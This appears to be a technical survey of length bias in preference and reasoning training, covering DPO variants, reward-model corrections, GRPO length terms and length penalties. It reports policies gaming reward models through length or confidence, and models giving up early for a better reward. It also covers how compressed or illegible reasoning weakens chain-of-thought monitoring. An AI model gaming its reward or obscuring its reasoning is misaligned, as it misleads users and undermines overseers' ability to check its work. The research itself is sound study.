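The KL penalty does little to stop a policy from writing more in the reference model's own style. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping at each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. A policy that halves this chance and changes nothing else doubles the average length, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.31 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.015 in units of reward. Real response lengths are less spread out than in this example, which makes the penalty for lengthening larger, but a small gain in reward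 can still outweigh it.

When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient β to 0.12, PPO's average output length fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT but stayed at about 250 on Stack and 97 on RLCD. A stronger KL penalty is therefore an unreliable way to control length, and it can also make outputs worse. The new policies won only 43 to 45 per cent of comparisons with the standard ones.

### DPO's sum over tokens

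DPO's implicit reward is β times a sum of token log-ratios, so it can depend on length even without a biased reward model. On the policy's own responses, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum tends to grow as a response gets longer. *LaSeR* (2025) shows that the summed log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in each of 32 attempts by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B at one competition problem. That model was trained for reasoning, not on preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to DPO.

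On fixed preference pairs, the log-ratios can also be negative, because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. Suppose every token in a pair has a log-ratio of −0.02, the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The sums are −4 and −2, so the preferred response has the lower sum only because it is longer. At β = 0.1, the pair's gradient coefficient is 0.055, compared with 0.045 if the lengths were swapped. DPO would then give slightly more weight to pairs in which the preferred response is longer.

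Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In their Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β produced longer answers.

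The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' own responses, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on responses from the trained policies. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as PPO exploits a reward model. The doubling in length supports this conclusion better than the correlation does, because a policy that used more formal words throughout would also build up a larger log-ratio in longer responses, even if it didn't tend to write more.

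### Length-controlled win rates

Testing a remedy for length bias requires an evaluation that doesn't reward length, but language-model judges often favour longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.96 between models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and the number of unique tokens in their answers.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval corrects for length bias with a regression that predicts the judge's choices from several inputs, including the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

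The length-controlled win rate only partly corrects for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent when it was told to write at different lengths. A gain of a few points could therefore still come from a change in length.

### R-DPO

Park and colleagues' method, R-DPO, subtracts a length penalty from the reward before deriving the DPO loss. Writing |y| for the number of tokens and α for the penalty per token, the reward becomes r(x, y) − α|y|, and the optimal policy is

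π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z.

In the three-response example, α = 0.01 lowers the rewards of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 2 to −0.5, 0 and 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy then changes as follows:

| | A (50 tokens) | B (100 tokens) | C (200 tokens) | Average length | Average original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 120 | 1.06 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 89 | 0.65 |

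If C deserves its score of 2, the penalty has made the policy much worse. If C is really worth 0, the true quality rises only from 0.38 to 0.39, because the penalty moves most of C's lost probability to A, which is the shortest response but no better than C.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z.

As in DPO, Z cancels. With s for the implicit reward, the loss for one pair is

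−log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected + α(|y_preferred| − |y_rejected|)).

The gradient coefficients are ±β σ(s_rejected − s_preferred − α(|y_preferred| − |y_rejected|)). At the start of training, DPO's coefficients are ±0.5β. With α = 0.005, they become ±0.38β if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, and ±0.62β if it is 100 tokens shorter.

The length term has a plus sign before α in the loss, even though it acts as a penalty, because it accounts for part of the annotators' preference for a longer answer and leaves less for the policy to learn. With a minus sign, training would push hardest on pairs with a longer preferred response and make the bias worse.

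As in DPO, the coefficient of a preferred response stays positive at any length. A length penalty in PPO or GRPO can make it negative. Under the reference policy in the example, C's advantage is +1.5 without a penalty, +0.3 with α = 0.01 and −0.9 with α = 0.02.

Park and colleagues found that R-DPO kept answers much closer to the starting model's length. With β = 0.05, the penalised models wrote answers about as long as those from plain DPO with β = 0.5. Their win rates were close to 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries when GPT-4 judged the answers. They also had a larger KL divergence from the reference model, so a model can move far from the reference without writing longer answers.

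Those comparisons change β as well as the length penalty. At the same β, Park and colleagues report a mild improvement on dialogue and a slight decline on summaries, neither statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues, however, estimate that the decline on summaries is significant at β = 0.05, where they put the win rate at about 56 per cent without the penalty and 45 per cent with it. With 256 test prompts, that fall is about 2.5 standard errors. Some of it could come from GPT-4's bias towards longer answers.

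The penalty also changed how training progressed on the dialogue task. Plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, by which point its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, only length and KL kept rising. R-DPO improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40 per cent of the KL and almost half the length. Length bias may therefore explain part of DPO's tendency to peak early, though this comparison covers only one setting.

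In 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 penalised settings, Lamparth and colleagues found that length still explained 19 to 37 per cent of the variance in implicit reward on the policies' own responses. But some correlation would remain even if the penalty had removed any learned preference for length, because log-ratios add up over tokens.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compared R-DPO with its own method and found that larger length penalties in R-DPO controlled length, but response quality fell. Its own method applies the length penalty earlier, to the scores that decide which response in a new pair is preferred. The size of the penalty is chosen to remove the length difference between winning and losing responses.

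### Averaging and down-sampling

SimPO, which has no reference model, scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Without the averaging, its loss would strongly favour longer responses. Suppose each token has a log-probability of −1 and β is 0.1. A preferred response of 200 tokens then scores −20, and a rejected one of 100 tokens scores −10. This pair is badly misranked under the loss, so its gradient coefficient is almost the largest possible. If the lengths were swapped, the coefficient would be close to zero. The training signal would therefore come almost entirely from pairs in which the preferred response is longer.

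With averaging, both pairs start with the same score difference. This probably explains why SimPO's length-controlled win rates fell so far when its developers removed the averaging. Averaging also divides a response's coefficient by its length, so each token in a 50-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token one.

SamPO, another 2024 variant of DPO, keeps the reference model and gives the two sums the same number of terms. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SamPO sums a random 100 of the preferred response's token log-ratios. In the earlier example, where every log-ratio was −0.02, both sums become −2 and the pair gets DPO's usual starting coefficient of 0.5β. The drawback is that the preferred response's other 100 tokens have no effect on that update.

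SimPO and SamPO remove a bias caused by summing over tokens, but they don't penalise length itself, so the policy can still learn to write longer answers if annotators prefer them. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the published tests of both methods don't separate the effect on quality from the reduction in length.

### Correcting the reward model

With a separate reward model, the simplest correction for length bias is to subtract a length penalty from the model's score. Singhal and colleagues tried this with PPO, but on WebGPT and Stack the reward did not improve during training. On WebGPT, length accounted for almost all of the reward gain, so a penalty would leave little to optimise. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the resulting policy won only 44 per cent of comparisons with standard PPO.

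They also balanced the preference data, removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The results varied widely:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
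| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The balanced reward model was barely better than chance on WebGPT and kept most of its length bias on RLCD. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203, and those answers won 57 per cent of comparisons with standard PPO. Balancing can therefore work well when the data contain patterns other than length that the reward model can learn.

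ODIN (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model, using two output layers, or heads, on a shared network. The heads are trained to predict preferences together, with one head's score correlated with length and the other's uncorrelated with it. PPO uses only the second head. *Loose lips sink ships* uses a similar idea, with a small extra model that captures the length bias and is not used in PPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model about 57 per cent of the time, even though its answers were shorter.

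In its developers' tests, ODIN produced better policies than an ordinary reward model at the same response length. In a later reimplementation by Bu and colleagues (2025), described in the same survey, ODIN won 28 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31 per cent. However, its answers averaged 206 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy, so this test did not compare the methods at equal length.

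### Losing useful detail

A uniform correction for length does not account for questions that need long answers. Bu and colleagues found that balanced data and two-headed reward models each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer response. Their method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. In one training run, it beat an ordinary reward model in 37 per cent of comparisons and lost in 28 per cent, with answers of 228 tokens compared with 261 for the ordinary model.

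### Moving the pressure to other biases

Reward models score other features too highly besides length, such as confident wording, and can give a lower score to a correct answer that admits uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one such feature can push the policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

They tested this with GRPO and a learned reward, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts with a KL penalty of β = 0.02. They subtracted 0, 0.04 or 0.08 from the reward for each token, with four runs per setting. The tests included multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how confident it was in each answer.

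| | Before training | No length penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer gets the higher confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The last row is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. At the largest penalty, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and both confidence measures were statistically significant. Training without the length penalty caused no such damage. The model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

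Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed cautious qualifications, which take up space, and that the reward model then favoured the more confident answers. This is plausible, but the experiment gives stronger evidence of harm than of that explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, with 15 of those 19 points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward after the penalty was applied, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. The damage also varied between runs, with a 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29 to 52 per cent at the largest penalty.

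A simple model shows how removing a length bias can change other features. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations and normally distributed under the reference model. At β = 1, the length term shifts the average of each feature by its correlation with length, so removing the term reverses that shift. If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, removing the term raises average confidence by 0.5. Average true quality falls by 0.3 if its correlation with length is 0.3, and rises by 0.3 if the correlation is −0.3.

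These correlations are properties of the reference model rather than the reward model, so the same corrected reward model can help one policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every response is known. Developers therefore have to examine responses from policies optimised against the corrected reward.

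Post-hoc reward calibration, a published correction, showed a similar problem in best-of-64 sampling. It estimates the average reward at each length across all prompts and subtracts it. Over five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-64 compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-controlled win rate fell below the uncorrected baseline for two reward models and rose above it for two others. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions with checked answers, the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

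A second method, mechanistic reward shaping, did better. It finds a direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long responses from short ones to the same prompt, then removes that direction. This brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the length-controlled win rate for four. For the fifth, the selected responses won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected baseline.

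Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO and ODIN, and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out bias substitution. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the best-of-64 tests. Twelve others reported better quality but did not adequately check for changes in other biases. The researchers recommend testing any correction with at least two reference models, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside answer quality.

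## Length terms for models that reason at length

Penalising length is riskier when a response contains a long chain of reasoning. Extra words in a chat answer may be padding that a biased reward model scores highly, but a reasoning model uses its tokens to work out the answer, so removing them can reduce accuracy. The evidence on this trade-off comes mainly from training with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics, and may not carry over to learned preference rewards.

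In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to reason for a requested number of tokens. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of the length added about the same amount of accuracy. Some reasoning is wasted, however. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote more than a page when asked for the sum of 1 and 1.

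A per-token penalty determines when further reasoning stops being worthwhile. Suppose the first token raises the chance of solving a problem by 0.05 percentage points, and this gain halves with every 1,000 tokens. With unlimited reasoning, the model would solve the problem 72 per cent of the time. If each token reduces the reward by 0.0001, the best length is about 2,300 tokens and the success rate is 58 per cent. Halving the penalty adds 1,000 tokens to the best length and 7 percentage points to the success rate.

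### The length term hidden in GRPO

GRPO affects length even when the reward ignores it. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides every token's gradient coefficient by the length of the response:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, advantage +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer, advantage −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) points out that GRPO's division of the loss by response length favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. Suppose a policy can either answer at once, in 100 tokens, or check its work for 1,000 tokens, and both routes lead to the same wrong answer. GRPO penalises the token that starts the short route ten times as heavily as the token that starts the long one, so probability moves to the long route even though it is no more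 accurate.

According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the net effect is to shorten responses when the model's accuracy is high and lengthen them when it is low. The paper describes this effect as modest in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, replaces the response length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, so all tokens with the same advantage have the same coefficient. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

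Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with checked answers. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. On the test sets, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Many researchers had taken growing responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work, but this result suggests that part of the growth came from the loss. Dr. GRPO removes both of GRPO's divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The same bias may affect older results, since all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined also divided by response length.

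*DAPO* (2025) averages over all the tokens in a group of responses, which also gives every token in the group equal weight. Each token's coefficient is its advantage divided by the group's total token count. Its developers had found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO's averaging barely discouraged. With Qwen2.5-32B, the change raised the score on the 2024 AIME only from 41 to 42 per cent, but they report more stable training and healthier growth in response length.

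Weighting every token equally gives long responses more total weight. If a group contains a correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000, with advantages of +1 and −1, the wrong answer has ten times the total weight. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a systematic negative bias, and *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory. But the exact policy gradient also sums over tokens, so the imbalance alone doesn't make the gradient estimate wrong on average, though long responses can make it noisier.

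### Penalties near the length limit

Training software cuts off responses at a maximum length, and a response without a final answer normally counts as wrong. This can punish sound reasoning just because it was unfinished. DAPO's developers first set the gradient to zero for responses that had been cut off, which raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 per cent. They later added a penalty that starts shortly before the limit:

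- 0 for up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096 for between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that.

The penalty is added to a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and GRPO then normalises the total to produce an advantage. At 18,432 tokens, a correct answer receives 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. Adding the penalty raised the score from 38 to 41 per cent. Because it does not apply to responses below 16,384 tokens, its main use is to stabilise training rather than to shorten ordinary reasoning.

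A much lower limit shortens reasoning. *DLER* (2025) gives no reward to any response that exceeds a target length. With an improved optimisation recipe, this simple rule matched or beat more complicated penalties. Training also needed less compute, because generation stops at the limit. Changing the penalty mostly moved models along the same trade-off between accuracy and length.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) makes several problems share one token limit, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. Tokens within the limit are not penalised, but long reasoning on the first problem leaves fewer tokens for the others. The paper reports better results than with explicit length penalties, and the reasoning stayed shorter when problems were posed one at a time.

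### Rewards relative to other responses

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, compared each response with others to the same problem. Their *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) defines

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct response receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ if λ is negative and zero otherwise. The trainer multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. For responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. Lengths of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,004 tokens give the same values, so the pressure towards shorter responses doesn't fade as the responses become similar in length.

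The length penalty slowed early training, so the developers switched it on only after a period of training without it. To make a short-reasoning version of the finished model, they trained it further with the penalty and a much lower maximum length. This version scored 60.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens, compared with 77.5 per cent for the long-reasoning model. The scores were much closer on the easier MATH-500 problems, at 94.6 and 96.2 per cent. The lower maximum length may have caused some of the drop in scores.

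### Penalising only correct answers

Kimi's reward still favours shorter responses among the wrong ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that a model could exploit this by giving short answers regardless of correctness. Arora and Zanette penalise only correct answers, using the reward

correct × [1 − α σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)],

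where "correct" is 1 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem. At α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. Even a very long correct answer earns at least 0.8, so it always beats a wrong one.

A per-token length penalty changes the incentive on hard problems. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of success with 1,000 tokens and a 15 per cent chance with 6,000, and each token reduces the reward by 0.0001.

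| Average reward | 1,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every answer | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Penalty on correct answers only | 0.045 | 0.06 |

A length penalty on every answer lets the model increase its reward by giving up early. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes that incentive and makes continuing the better option.

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 100 steps. At α = 0.1, its responses to MATH problems fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1 per cent. At α = 0.2, its AIME responses fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent. The penalty caused only part of this reduction in length, since reinforcement learning also shortened responses at α = 0. Compared with that run, the α = 0.2 run used 22 per cent fewer tokens on the AIME and 77 per cent fewer on GSM8K, a set of much easier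 problems. At α = 0.4, responses shortened quickly and the loss of accuracy was greater.

These runs did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in length. If they are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their standard deviation is α/√12, and the shortest response has a normalised advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

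The penalty weight α cancels out, as β does when the reward includes a KL penalty. Without the division, the advantage would be only 0.025 at α = 0.05. When Arora and Zanette restored the division, both length and accuracy fell sharply.

### Target lengths in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck let the user choose the length. They added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens to each prompt, with targets drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. Their first model, L1-Exact, trained with the reward

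correct − 0.0003 × |target − length|.

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, whether the response is too long or too short. L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit instead. Its reward for a correct answer is 0.5 + 0.0003 × (target − length), kept between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets 0. A correct answer gets 0.5 at the target length, 0.8 if 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if 1,000 tokens longer. In both cases, GRPO computes the advantage from the combined reward.

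The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on mathematics. L1-Exact missed its target lengths by about 3 per cent on average in mathematics, but by 20 to 40 per cent in other subjects. Its accuracy was about 1 per cent below that of the same model trained without length targets. L1-Max matched that model's accuracy, often with as few as half the tokens L1-Exact needed. But the comparison model had also been trained with a 4,000-token limit, so these results don't show that L1 matches the accuracy of reasoning at unrestricted length.

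The benefit was clearer at very short budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, where L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, a method that interrupts the model when its budget runs out. Training on short targets evidently taught the model to fit its reasoning within the budget. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial use of both L1 rewards, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

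### Losses on hard problems

Average accuracy can hide losses on the problems that most need long reasoning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested four models trained to reason more briefly, alongside the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. The table shows scores on the benchmarks where the original model did worst and best, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | Hardest benchmark | Easiest benchmark |
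|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4 (14,032) | 92.1 (3,994) |
| LCR1 | 36.3 (7,960) | 89.1 (1,546) |
| Laser-DE | 36.7 (5,048) | 92.4 (1,580) |
| AdaptThink | 39.3 (11,678) | 90.6 (2,011) |
| DLER | 35.6 (3,288) | 93.2 (1,650) |

Laser-DE and DLER removed about 60 per cent of the tokens on the easiest benchmark and became slightly more accurate, but both lost accuracy on the hardest. AdaptThink kept its accuracy on the hardest benchmark by removing only 17 per cent of the tokens. LCR1 lost about three points of accuracy on both benchmarks, so the losses aren't always confined to the hardest one.

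### Collapse to very short answers

A length penalty can also shorten responses until the model no longer reasons effectively. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, a correct answer earned 1 + 0.3(1 − length/limit), and a wrong one earned −β(1 − length/limit). The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, with average tokens in brackets.

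| Training step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (5,553) |
| 400 | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.8 (2,778) | 87.8 (2,879) | 86.8 (3,874) |
| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 82.8 (1,812) |
| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 66.2 (1,453) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers make collapse almost inevitable, while penalties on correct answers alone cause it only sometimes. Their wider comparison of 11 rewards supports this, but the runs with different values of β are weak evidence because one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed, and the run with the largest β took longer to collapse than the one with the smallest. The printed formula also gives wrong answers more reward as they get longer, whereas the paper's explanation depends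 on longer wrong answers being penalised.

The table suggests a simpler pattern, with accuracy falling sharply in each collapsed run once responses averaged fewer than about 2,000 tokens. Responses in the first run with β = 0 still averaged more than that when training ended, but they were getting shorter, so the run might have collapsed with more training.

GRPO's normalisation is a plausible cause. If wrong answers carry a length penalty, it magnifies even a gap of a few tokens when every answer in a group is wrong. With 16 responses a normalised advantage can't exceed 4, so the advantages don't diverge, although Lee and colleagues describe them that way. The danger is that the updates keep pushing length in the same direction and don't weaken as the lengths converge.

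ACOER rewards brevity only in correct answers. It measures length against a running average of recent correct answers and reduces the reward for brevity when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, the model trained with ACOER used 62 per cent fewer tokens than the starting model, with similar accuracy.

### Budgets that follow difficulty

Several methods from 2026 vary the length penalty by problem. *PACE* (2026) weakens it when few of the sampled responses are correct. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises responses near the length limit, and for correct answers it multiplies this penalty by the solve rate raised to a power γ. At γ = 2, a correct answer gets 81 per cent of the full penalty on a problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent on a problem that it solves 10 per cent of the time. Responses that reach the limit without finishing always get the full penalty, because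 otherwise the model could use its whole budget on hard problems with little penalty.

Some problems are beyond the model at any response length, so a low solve rate doesn't prove that more reasoning would help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) therefore compares the accuracy of short and long responses to each question. It adds the ratio of response length to the length limit to the reward if the long responses are more accurate, subtracts it if the short ones are, and leaves the reward unchanged if they tie. The paper calls this a secondary signal, but it can be as large as the reward for correctness. When long responses are more accurate, a wrong answer at the limit earns 1, as much as a correct answer would earn without the length term.

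Other methods adjust the penalty during training or let the user set it through an effort level. *LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) treats length as a constraint and adapts the penalty's weight during training, because a fixed weight is hard to tune and doesn't keep up with the model's changing ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable effort level, trained with a per-token penalty that falls exponentially as the effort level rises. In the earlier example, each halving of the penalty added 1,000 tokens, so equal steps in effort would add equal amounts of reasoning. The paper derives the same linear relationship between effort and reasoning length for problems on which the benefit of extra tokens declines exponentially.

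### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

Developers and users read a model's reasoning partly to check why it gave an answer, and shorter reasoning could make this easier or harder. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that long-winded reasoning burdens human readers and makes oversight by weaker models less effective. But a short text can be easy to read and still leave out steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility separately from coverage, defined as whether the text contains every step a reader needs to reach the answer.

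In *ExpThink* (2026), compression reduced the use of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" by 79 per cent, while accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.3 per cent. The paper concludes that training mainly removed needless hesitation. Those words can also show a reader where the model was unsure, and counting them doesn't show whether compression removed that information.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested what a reader can learn from shortened reasoning. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using a hard length limit, L1's target lengths or Kimi's group comparison. They measured how much the reasoning helped other language models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. This benefit fell in 11 of 15 settings. With L1's method, Olmo3-7B's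 reasoning became about 70 per cent shorter and the benefit roughly halved. With Kimi's, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65 per cent shorter and the benefit rose slightly.

Most of the decline came from the trained models answering less consistently, which makes them harder to predict even when they explain themselves clearly. In a second test, the researchers added misleading hints or information about what the user wanted to hear. A monitor that read only the reasoning could usually tell when these additions had changed the answer, except after very heavy compression. Since the readers in both tests were language models, the results are only indirect evidence about human readers.

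Reasoning can become unreadable even without pressure to be brief. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found nonsensical phrases and random words in the reasoning of several models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses had grown steadily longer during training. Length penalties can also have other side effects. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, reports that Qwen3-4B took more shortcuts and more often refused tasks involving fraud or deception after training with a length penalty on correct answers, but it found no critically bad effects.
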